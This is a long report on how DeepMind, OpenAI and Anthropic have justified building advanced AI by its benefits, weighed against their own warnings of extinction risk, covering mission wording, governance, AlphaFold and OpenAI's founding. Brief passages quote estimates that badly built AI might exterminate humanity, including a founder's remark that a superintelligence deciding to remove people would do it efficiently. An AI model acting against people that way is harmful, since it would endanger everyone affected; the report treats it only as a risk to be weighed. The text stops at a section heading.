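# How AI companies have justified building AI by its benefits to humanity: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic from 2010 to 2026

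## What the companies were justifying, and which documents count

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable general-purpose AI models in the world. Since DeepMind opened in 2010, the people who run these companies have publicly offered a benefit-based justification for their work, arguing that building advanced AI is right because of the good it will do, usually for humanity as a whole. They have also said that the technology might kill everyone.

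In May 2023 the chief executives of all three companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

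On 26 October 2026 Anthropic put the promise and the warning into one legal document, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses in the filing of the capitalised term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity". Anthropic told investors that it could not assure them of achieving that purpose, and that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) set this warning beside the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chance of AI destroying humanity is between 10% and 25%.

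The leaders' sincerity does not settle whether their argument for building AI is good. One response to their warnings is to doubt that they mean them, though a warning can be both sincere and good publicity. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), for example, raised the question of whether the warnings were a marketing ploy.

DeepMind began in London in 2010 as a laboratory for building general AI systems, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with another of its AI teams, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis.

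Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Since 2019 it has raised money from investors through a for-profit arm. It makes ChatGPT, and Altman is its chief executive.

After leaving OpenAI, Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five others. Anthropic makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

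### Three terms

All three companies use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and OpenAI has defined it in at least three ways. Its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The OpenAI Mission*, a March 2019 post by two of OpenAI's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, changed "highly autonomous" to "automated". *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

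The last change matters because the Charter's definition could in principle be tested against the labour market, and a system might pass that test without ever making a scientific discovery. Being generally smarter than humans is much harder to measure, but it is closer to what the grander promises about science and medicine require. Fortune (2024) pointed out that other AI researchers do not all accept OpenAI's definition of AGI, and that the term did not appear in the company's own five-level scale of progress. This report uses the Charter's definition unless a company gives another.

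Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. OpenAI has sometimes defined it more strictly, as a system more intelligent than all humans put together.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The 2023 statement mentioned only extinction. The wider term also covers a future in which everyone survives but lives under a permanent tyranny, so a company that warns of existential risk acknowledges a wider range of dangers than one that warns only of extinction.

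### The chain of premises

No company sets out its justification as a formal argument. Put together from their various texts, it has five premises:

1. Advanced AI would bring a very large benefit.
2. People need AI to get that benefit, or to get it soon enough.
3. This company should be one of those that build it.
4. The danger is acceptable, or the company can make it so.
5. The company may decide this on behalf of everyone else.

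The conclusion needs all five, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the next.

The companies write most freely about the size of the benefit. In the 2023 post, OpenAI promised abundance, a faster-growing economy and new scientific knowledge. Western Standard's *Anthropic’s IPO filing cautions AI could pose risks to humanity* quotes passages from Anthropic's prospectus that offer the hope of cures for major diseases. There is real evidence for such hopes in AlphaFold, the system Google DeepMind points to, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and has led to much new work in biology since 2020. But AlphaFold is a specialised tool. It supports the claim that AI can bring large benefits, but if anything it weakens the claim that people need *general* AI to get them, since someone could want many more tools like it without wanting AGI.

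To justify building AI itself, a company has to show that the world will go better if it takes part than if it doesn't, and good intentions cannot establish that. OpenAI asserted in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic gives a different reason in *Making AI systems you can rely on*. It hopes to start a "race to the top" in which developers compete to be the safest.

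Headline estimates of the danger also leave out how likely a catastrophe would be without Anthropic. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 20% if the company stays out. If its safety research lowers the chance to 18%, joining was the right choice, however frightening 18% sounds. If its models make rivals hurry and the chance rises to 22%, joining was the wrong choice by the same reasoning. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is for the total risk, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic raises or lowers it.

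The companies argue least for their right to decide. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a share that carries 50.1% of the vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, and people who own no shares have no vote, though a catastrophe would harm them too. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said this was "not an ordinary technology risk" but a question of governance. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second kind of prospectus.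 In a lawsuit mentioned in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

### Three arguments that recur

The inevitability argument is that advanced AI will be built whatever one company does, so a careful company should be among the builders. It supports the premise that this company should build. It also makes the danger easier to accept, because a company can hardly be blamed for a risk that would exist without it. But every company that acts on the argument adds a competitor, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

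The resource argument is that the mission needs very large sums, so raising capital and selling products serve it. Brockman and Sutskever used it in 2019 to explain OpenAI's new legal structure, whose purpose was "to raise more capital" for safe AGI. Like the inevitability argument, it supports the premise that this company should build AI, in this case by explaining how a company with a charitable purpose can behave commercially. It does not support the other four premises. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. A company with bills that large must also keep selling, which is a reason to ask whether the mission has begun to serve the need for money.

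According to the opportunity-cost argument, delay is itself harmful because people lose the benefits that AI would have brought sooner. Amodei drew on personal experience to make this argument on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In a message reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he recalled losing his father to a disease that later became curable. The argument bears on the premise that people need AI to get the benefit soon enough. It also bears on whether the danger is acceptable, because it counts the harm of waiting, though it does not establish how great that harm is. Two months earlier, Amodei had written that slowing down for "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and had judged the delay worth it.

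In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that because the upside was so great, it did not believe that stopping AGI for good was "possible or desirable". The phrase combines two of these arguments, with "possible" referring to inevitability and "desirable" to opportunity cost. A reader can accept either argument and reject the other.

### Six questions for any of these texts

A reader can restate the premises as questions and use them to examine a mission statement or a long essay. What benefit does the company promise, and to whom? Why should this company build the technology? What danger does it admit? What limits does it accept on its own conduct? How does it pay for the work?

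Anthropic's prospectus is written for investors, but it describes AI's benefits as benefits to humanity: faster science, economic growth and cures. Anthropic presents itself as the right company to build AI because its founders set it up to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. It acknowledges existential risk from AI, and its money comes from selling Claude and shares.

It is hardest to find out what limits a company accepts on building AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Yet in his message on the first day of trading, Amodei promised without any such condition that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems". Whether the filing or the message should count for more depends on what kind of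 document each one is.

### What each kind of document can show

The certificate of incorporation, which legally creates a company, has the highest standing. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate gave its purpose as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that every later version up to 2024 has "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. A company can change this text only by filing an amendment with the state, so any new wording is deliberate and dated. The clause is good evidence of what the company has legally committed to, but poor evidence of what it will do, since almost any conduct would fit it. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce the purpose, but the wider public cannot.

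Tax filings rank close behind. American nonprofits must describe their mission to the tax authority every year, so OpenAI's returns can show the year in which a phrase disappeared, though they seldom show why. Willison notes that Anthropic does not have to file such descriptions.

A prospectus also carries legal liability. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) describes the form as part due diligence and part sales pitch. Lawyers list every conceivable risk because an omission can lead to a lawsuit, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. A warning of catastrophe in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of belief than the same warning in an essay. Mowshowitz, however, thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the filing,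 to sound like a normal company. Legal caution and the need to attract investors probably both influenced the text, so neither its warnings nor its reassurances show exactly what the leaders think.

A charter is a public promise that no court enforces, but it is still useful evidence when its terms are specific, because anyone can compare them with what the company later did. A Los Angeles Times columnist recalled Google's motto "Don't be evil", which dates from the time of its 2004 share offering. By 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission had charged the company with deceiving consumers about their privacy.

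Ordinary company posts rank lower. They show what a company wanted customers, recruits and officials to hear at the time. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, for example, promises AI "in service of humanity" and calls the company "clear-eyed about the risks", but an outsider could not use either phrase to show that the company had broken its word.

A leader's personal essay does not commit the company to anything, and may not commit its author either. But it is often the best place to see the reasoning, because the writer has room to connect the benefit to the danger and to answer objections. Interviews and public remarks are the least authoritative sources. Leaders are sometimes franker in them, but a journalist chooses the questions and cuts the answers, and an estimate like Amodei's 10% to 25% is easily repeated without its conditions.

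The more binding a text is, the less argument it tends to contain. The certificate sets out what Anthropic must do, and Amodei explains in his essays why he thinks it should. On pacing, his message is a clear statement of intent from the person in charge, and the prospectus is the better guide to what Anthropic was prepared to tell investors while liable for errors.

### Why dated copies matter

Companies edit their web pages, often without notice, so the current page is unreliable evidence of what a company used to say. The Wayback Machine, a public web archive, stores copies of pages with the date of capture. In a copy from October 2014, DeepMind's *Who We Are* gives the mission as "Solve Intelligence" and the founding year as 2011. The current page gives the founding year as 2010 and includes a promise that AI will benefit everyone.

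Substantive changes can look just as minor. In *We want AI to benefit the world*, an older page about safety and ethics, DeepMind wrote that its approach meant "ruling out the use of AI technology in certain fields". Google DeepMind's newer page, *Responsibility & Safety*, opens with a set of AI principles and an internal review council. OpenAI has made small changes even to the Charter's introduction. In a copy from January 2023, OpenAI is "releasing a charter", while on the current page the Charter "describes" the company's principles.

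OpenAI's account of its own structure changed much more. As late as April 2024, OpenAI was still telling visitors to *Our vision for the future of AGI* that its "capped-profit model drives our commitment to safety". Under that model, it limited investors' returns and passed the excess to its nonprofit. By October 2025, OpenAI had added a note to *Planning for AGI and beyond* warning that the post's description of its structure was out of date. Such notes are uncommon. Without one, a reader can usually tell only that the wording changed between two stored copies. If those copies are a year or more apart, it may be impossible to tell whether the new wording came before or after the decision it seems to explain.

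## DeepMind, 2010 to 2022: solve intelligence, then everything else

DeepMind's early justification for building AI was that it would "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". Its three founders were Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy and video game designer who later took a doctorate in neuroscience; Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand who had written his thesis on superintelligent machines; and Mustafa Suleyman, who had known Hassabis since their schooldays.

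### Which wording came when

Hassabis described his plan in public before the name DeepMind was known. In *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, an interview published by the Kurzweil Library on 12 August 2010, he proposed finding the algorithms the brain uses, for example to get from seeing an image to thinking about it, and building them into an AGI system. The interview covered only his method and didn't mention benefits or dangers.

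Two days later he spoke on the same subject at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected machine intelligence to improve itself explosively. Legg spoke there too, on how to measure intelligence, according to the list of talks in *some singularity summit 2010 videos now up* (2010). Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article, reports that the company's logo first appeared in public on Hassabis's opening slide. Hassabis had come mainly to meet Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference, and Thiel went on to supply £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. Thiel had made the opportunity-cost argument at the previous year's summit, before DeepMind existed. He said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to come, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline.

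Hodson also writes that DeepMind's mission statement has been the same since the company's official founding on 15 November 2010. He cites no document from that year, and the dated evidence starts later. "Solve intelligence", on its own, was on DeepMind's website in October 2014. The longer wording comes from talks. IBTimes UK (2015) quoted it as DeepMind's primary mission in a report on a speech Hassabis gave at Google's Zeitgeist event. In May 2015, 33rd Square's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015) described the event as recent. In a public lecture at Oxford in February 2016, Hassabis (2016) divided the mission into two steps, first solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. He said that DeepMind put its mission this way, "or at least I do", which suggests that the longer version was partly his own wording.

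A softer variant, "Solve intelligence. Use it to make the world a better place", comes from an undated profile on Escape the City, a careers site. The profile says "we" and mentions DeepMind's sale to Google, so the company's staff evidently wrote it after the sale. Journalists loosened the phrase further, as when Whipple (2018), in *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, described Hassabis's mission as using AI to solve "everything in our lives".

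The public evidence from 2010 shows a plan to build AGI, with no stated purpose beyond it. The founders may have used the full slogan among themselves that year, but the claim that "solve everything else" was DeepMind's founding statement relies on Hodson's later account.

The variants also differ in that "everything else" claims AI could solve any problem, while "a better place" claims this power would do good. Neither specifies who would benefit or rules out a system that solves only the problems its owner cares about.

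### Why solving intelligence would solve everything else

At Oxford, Hassabis gave his fullest early account of the reasoning. He used "solving intelligence" to mean building general-purpose learning algorithms, each able to learn many different tasks from raw data without programmers writing rules for them. He contrasted this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers had hand-coded its knowledge of chess, and it could not have played noughts and crosses unless they had reprogrammed it from scratch.

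DeepMind's main method was reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, observes the results and gradually learns which actions bring it closer to a goal. DeepMind first showed the method working at scale on old Atari video games. The agent received only the pixels on the screen, about 30,000 numbers per frame, and an instruction to maximise the score. It had to learn for itself which object it controlled and what earned points. Hassabis said that after about a day of practice at Space Invaders, it played better than any human. DeepMind's researchers used the same settings for every game.

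Go was much harder because each turn offers about 200 possible moves, and there are too many possible games to search. DeepMind's AlphaGo used two neural networks, programs that adjust themselves in response to examples. One learned to suggest a few plausible moves. The other learned to estimate who was winning, from 30 million positions, each from a different game AlphaGo played against itself. Together they let AlphaGo search only the promising lines of play, and only a few moves deep. It beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in Seoul the following March.

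Hassabis then had to explain how work on games would lead to solving "everything else". He argued that climate, disease, energy, macroeconomics and particle physics had become so complex that even an Einstein might not live long enough to master one of them and still have time to innovate. Scientists also had more data than they could handle. He thought a general learning algorithm could find the structure in that data, and he dreamed of making "AI scientists", or at least AI that assisted human ones. He told the Guardian, as quoted in the company history *Google DeepMind*, that DeepMind was working on "potentially a meta-solution to any problem", meaning a method for finding solutions. If such a method exists, people who care about cancer or clean energy have reason to support work on AI before work on their own problem.

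This is an argument for the premise that people need AI to get the benefits, which many later mission statements simply assert. But the evidence Hassabis offered from games supported less than it seemed to. DeepMind's algorithm could learn different Atari games, but an agent that had mastered Space Invaders had to start again to learn another. Hodson points out that the program that had mastered Breakout would have failed if someone had moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen. Hassabis also argued that reinforcement learning, if researchers could perfect it, would be enough for human-level intelligence, because human brains use it. Brains do use a form of it, but they also do a great deal else, and later in the lecture he said that full intelligence would also need memory and other advances.

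He liked to call DeepMind an "Apollo programme" for AI, after the American effort to put people on the Moon. When he used the phrase in 2015 the company had over 100 researchers, and by the Oxford lecture it had about 200 scientists and engineers. He meant that DeepMind had gathered an unusual concentration of talent around one very ambitious goal. That was a fair description of the company, but the comparison is weaker as a justification. Everyone could see whether a person had walked on the Moon, but researchers do not agree on what would count as solving intelligence. Elected politicians also voted on Apollo's budget every year. DeepMind's money came from private investors and then from Google, so nobody outside the company had a comparable say in whether the project was worth its risks.

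### Which problems are short of intelligence

The slogan is true of a problem only if a lack of intelligence is all that keeps people from solving it. Go is such a problem. The rules are fixed, a computer can easily play millions of games, and each game has a clear winner, so a player needs only better thinking to play perfectly.

Few of the problems on Hassabis's list are like this. Hodson stresses that reinforcement learning depends on a reward, a signal of whether the program is doing well, and that clear rewards are rare in the real world. His example is climate change. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air is a reasonable measure of success for the planet, but an oil company cares about its share price. A cleverer program cannot settle which measure should win, because that is a conflict between people. More intelligence would help with parts of the problem, such as finding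 better materials for batteries, and cheap enough clean energy would make the political conflict much easier to resolve.

Macroeconomics lacks the right kind of data. There is one world economy, major crises are rare, and nobody can rerun the 2008 financial crash with a different interest rate. A very intelligent economist would still have to choose between theories that fit the few cases equally well. In medicine, intelligence can help choose which molecule to test, but finding out whether it is safe means giving it to patients and waiting, and trials are very expensive.

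DeepMind met such limits itself when it moved into health care. In 2016 it set up a division under Suleyman to develop Streams, a program that would warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. The work depended on confidential records, and the British information commissioner found that one of the partner hospitals had broken the law in handling them. The problem was one of permission and trust, which better algorithms would not have solved.

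The best reply on Hassabis's behalf is that intelligence is unusually good at making up for other shortages. A better scientist needs fewer experiments, an engineer can make an expensive thing cheap, and a good negotiator can find a deal that nobody else had seen. AGI might do all of this at once. This is enough to support the claim that AI would help with nearly every problem. The claim that AI would *solve* everything else also assumes that enough thinking can ultimately replace experiments, money and political agreement, and Hassabis did not argue for that in the lecture.

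### What the founders thought about danger

The slogan contains nothing about danger in any of its forms, though at least one of the founders thought the danger enormous.

In 2011 Legg answered written questions about AI risk for LessWrong, an online forum. Assuming no catastrophe interrupted progress, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He said he did not know how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction within a year or so of reaching human level, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that nobody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently.

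Legg gave his 5% to 50% in answer to a question about what would follow if someone built AI badly. It is therefore not a forecast that AI will kill everyone, and it is not comparable with Amodei's later estimate of 10% to 25%. It does show that a founder of DeepMind thought the technology his company was trying to build could have as much as a 50% chance of causing human extinction if it was built badly.

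In the questionnaire, Legg also gave a reason for carrying on. Asked whether researchers should first work out how to make AI provably friendly to humans, he described this as a "chicken and egg" problem. He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so they could hardly say how to make one safe. Some theory was possible, but without a concrete understanding of AGI, abstract analysis would be "very shaky". On this view, people learn to make AI safe partly by making AI. The weak point is that understanding a design doesn't require building it at full scale, and a researcher could study small systems for a long time without trying to reach human level. Legg also thought too few people were aware of the risk, but he feared that if large companies or governments began to panic in secret, the result might be an arms race.

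Legg was open about these opinions. He told TIME that he often brought up the possibility of AGI and its risks in conversation to see how people reacted, since many found the idea "completely bonkers". By contrast, Hodson reports that DeepMind felt it had to proceed cautiously to avoid frightening the public with the prospect of AGI, and that its researchers needed several layers of internal approval before submitting work to journals.

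Hassabis's Oxford lecture fits this pattern. After more than fifty minutes on games and science, he gave one short passage to ethics. He said that people must use AI ethically and responsibly, like any powerful new technology, and that the debate should start now although human-level AI was "decades away". He was describing misuse by people, whereas Legg had talked about a machine that might act against them. Legg had also given even odds of human-level AI by 2028, only twelve years after the lecture. The two men may have disagreed, and nobody knew who was right. But the Oxford audience heard only the more reassuring view, from the person asking for their support.

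### The sale to Google and the fight for independence

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014) gave the reported price as £400 million, or about $650 million, though IBTimes UK put it at £300 million. According to Hodson, Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched out a plan to pay for research by designing games. Hassabis said at Oxford that the company joined Google "to accelerate our mission". OpenAI used the same argument about resources five years later to explain its for-profit arm. In 2015 Hassabis also described the two companies' missions as much the same, since Google wanted to organise the world's information and AGI would turn unstructured information into knowledge that people could use. The IBTimes UK report listed near-term applications including predictive health care and better YouTube recommendations.

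The sale meant that Google would own any AGI DeepMind built, and with it the means of solving everything else if AGI could do that. DeepMind's founders tried to deal with this by contract. Hodson, relying on an unnamed person familiar with the deal, reports that before the sale went through the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, to a panel called the Ethics Board. According to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Suleyman was the leader keenest to press Google for such a board.

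This was a serious limit to ask of a buyer, and it shows that the founders had thought about who should control AGI as well as how to build it. But it restricted only what Google could do with the technology, not DeepMind's work on building it. Neither company named the board's members publicly, and the public had no way to find out whether it ever met. Another of Hodson's sources said that all three founders, whose work the board was meant to oversee, sat on it. DeepMind would not answer Hodson's detailed questions, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

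The agreement evidently did not protect the rest of DeepMind's work. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced that its new health division would absorb DeepMind's health team, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospital's consent and that Google could not use the data for its other products. An outside panel had been overseeing the health work, but one member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. Julian Huppert, the panel's chair, defended it as more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members were free to speak in public.

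DeepMind's losses made independence harder. In 2017 it lost £282 million. It spent £200 million on staff and earned £54 million from other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group. It had little to bargain with except its reputation and the loyalty of its researchers.

In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's managers had spent years seeking a legal structure that would give the laboratory more autonomy, and that Google had ended the talks. The founders had earlier proposed a structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Hassabis told his staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. By the founders' own reasoning, which had not changed, DeepMind was now building AGI under unsafe conditions. They had accepted Google's money to go faster, and by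 2021 they could not easily have afforded to leave.

### AlphaFold becomes the evidence

For its first eight years, DeepMind's best-known achievements were in games. That changed with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Scientists had been trying to calculate it from the order alone for about half a century.

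AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence and searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape. A neural network combines these clues into an estimate of how all the positions relate to one another, refines the estimate repeatedly and produces coordinates for the atoms. It also gives a confidence score for each part of the structure, so biologists know which parts to trust.

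The evidence that AlphaFold works is unusually good because people outside DeepMind ran the test. Every two years, the organisers of a competition called CASP give research teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published, and ask them to predict the shapes. An early version of AlphaFold came first in 2018. In 2020 a redesigned version reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and 87 on the hardest proteins. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment. In the paper that DeepMind's team published in *Nature* in July 2021, the typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

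That month DeepMind released the program's code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures, including nearly every human protein. By July 2022 the database held more than 200 million. Laboratories had worked out fewer than 200,000 by experiment in the history of the field. IMD's *Inside the rebel mind of Google's AI pioneer* (2021) listed the protein result as the latest in DeepMind's run of successes after Atari and Go. In 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The result showed that "everything else" meant more than board games, and because the release was free, researchers everywhere could benefit, not only Google's customers.

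AlphaFold is a specialised tool, so it is much weaker evidence for the argument Hassabis had made at Oxford, in which general intelligence came first and science second. Its engineers designed it around the geometry of proteins and the record of their evolution, and it cannot play Go or read a biology paper. It also fails the test Hassabis applied to Deep Blue, whether a system could do anything else without its makers starting again. Nor did it depend on reinforcement learning, the method he had put at the core of DeepMind's work. DeepMind trained the network mainly on about 170,000 known protein structures from a public archive that experimental scientists had been filling since 1971.

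Protein structure prediction had a clear measure of success and decades of carefully checked data, most of it publicly funded. It still needed a good enough way to learn from that data, so the slogan applied almost exactly. It is hard to name another problem on Hassabis's list, from climate to macroeconomics, on which others had already done so much of the work.

Even within biology, AlphaFold had limits. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. Many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape, and AlphaFold made confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins. The 2021 version was not built to show how a drug attaches to a protein or what a single mutation does. Hodson had written in 2019 that such predictions could help scientists treat Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. They may yet do so, but by the end of 2022 no approved drug had come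 from AlphaFold.

DeepMind's original plan still had some merit. The laboratory might never have attracted the people who made AlphaFold if it had set out to predict protein shapes, and they used neural-network techniques that researchers had first developed for other purposes. Work on general methods does help people build specialised tools, which is a good reason to fund broad research in AI. But it does not justify building AGI, which is what Legg's estimates of the danger were about.

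## OpenAI, 2015 to 2019: from nonprofit laboratory to capped-profit company

OpenAI was founded in large part because Google had bought DeepMind. Its founders thought that AGI might do enormous good or end human life, and they didn't want Google to build it first. In December 2015 they started a nonprofit laboratory that would publish its research and share its patents with the world. By the end of 2019 OpenAI had a for-profit arm, a billion dollars from Microsoft and a language model that it had at first declined to release in full.

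### From fear to building

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, under the heading "Why you should fear machine intelligence". He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. That June he joked at a conference that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime, according to *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015). He added that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

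In an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, Altman explained why this belief had not led him to try to stop AI or keep away from it. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence released through Musk's later lawsuit or published by OpenAI in its own defence. Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

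This is the inevitability argument in its simplest form, and Altman gave no reason for its main premise. He also considered only whether people could stop AI, not whether they could slow it down, which is easier. If a slower pace would leave more time for safety research, the argument does not show that a new competitor would help. Altman also wanted OpenAI to be first, which would require it to go faster than Google.

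By late June Altman's mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought the safest kind of future. He suggested that five people should govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology "for the good of the world" and decide what that meant where it was not obvious. Musk agreed to everything. Neither man discussed why five wealthy technologists should decide this for everyone else. They dropped this plan, and by November Altman was proposing a small board whose bylaws would require its consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

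Musk's main concern was Google. According to Fortune (2023), he said he had imagined OpenAI as an open-source counterweight to Google's power in AI, and that it came out of conversations with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Musk and Hassabis competed to recruit Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google, and Musk called Sutskever's decision to join the "linchpin" of OpenAI's success. In February 2016 Musk told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technical chief, wrote that they too worried Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

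The emails contain no evidence that Hassabis wanted one. DeepMind's founders had used the secret Ethics Board agreement to try to keep Google from controlling AGI. OpenAI's founders may not have known about the agreement. If so, two groups with much the same worry were racing each other partly because one did not know what the other had negotiated.

The new laboratory increased competition from its first day. On the morning of the launch, 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and he asked Musk to let him raise everyone's pay. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding researcher's salary of $175,000. Two months later Musk was calling for "a high sense of urgency". The founders tried to make AI arrive sooner, but their emails don't prove that they succeeded, since Google was already spending heavily.

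### What the launch post promised

*Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), the launch post, gave the organisation's goal as developing AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without having to earn a financial return. The reasoning was that a nonprofit can choose research for the good it does, whereas a company with shareholders has to favour research it can sell. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware three days before the launch, set it up as a non-stock corporation, so it had no shareholders to pay.

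Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the post, wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. They were promising to spread AI itself, not only the wealth or medicine that might come from it. OpenAI would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish their papers and code and would share any patents with the world, but even in 2015 it did not promise to publish everything.

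They said much less about what the benefit would be. Hassabis had a list that ran from disease to particle physics, but the launch post says only that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society. It is just as brief about the danger, saying it was "equally hard to imagine" how much AI could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly. Ten months earlier, one of OpenAI's two chairmen had written that AI might kill everyone, but nothing in the post suggests this. The post does not mention Google either. It says only that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own self-interest.

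The drafts help explain the wording. In November Brockman told Musk that he wanted to change the conversation so that it was about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", which he thought was the best way to make OpenAI a leading institution. On 8 December Musk sent Altman an opening passage and reminded him that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent". Both men's versions warned against concentrated power and told recruits that the pay was low compared with other offers. The published version omitted the warning about power and replaced "the pay is low" with "the work is difficult".

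None of this means that the founders were insincere about humanity. From the beginning, benefiting humanity was both OpenAI's reason for existing and its best recruiting argument. Google and Facebook could pay the people it wanted to hire far more, and a moral purpose was the one thing OpenAI could offer that those companies could not. Altman reported on launch day that the team was in good spirits because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

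Most of the money that was supposed to free OpenAI from the need for a financial return never came. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would look hopeless beside Google's spending and told them to announce $1 billion, promising to cover whatever others did not. The post said that funders had "committed" $1 billion. In its reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else.

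### The missing "safely"

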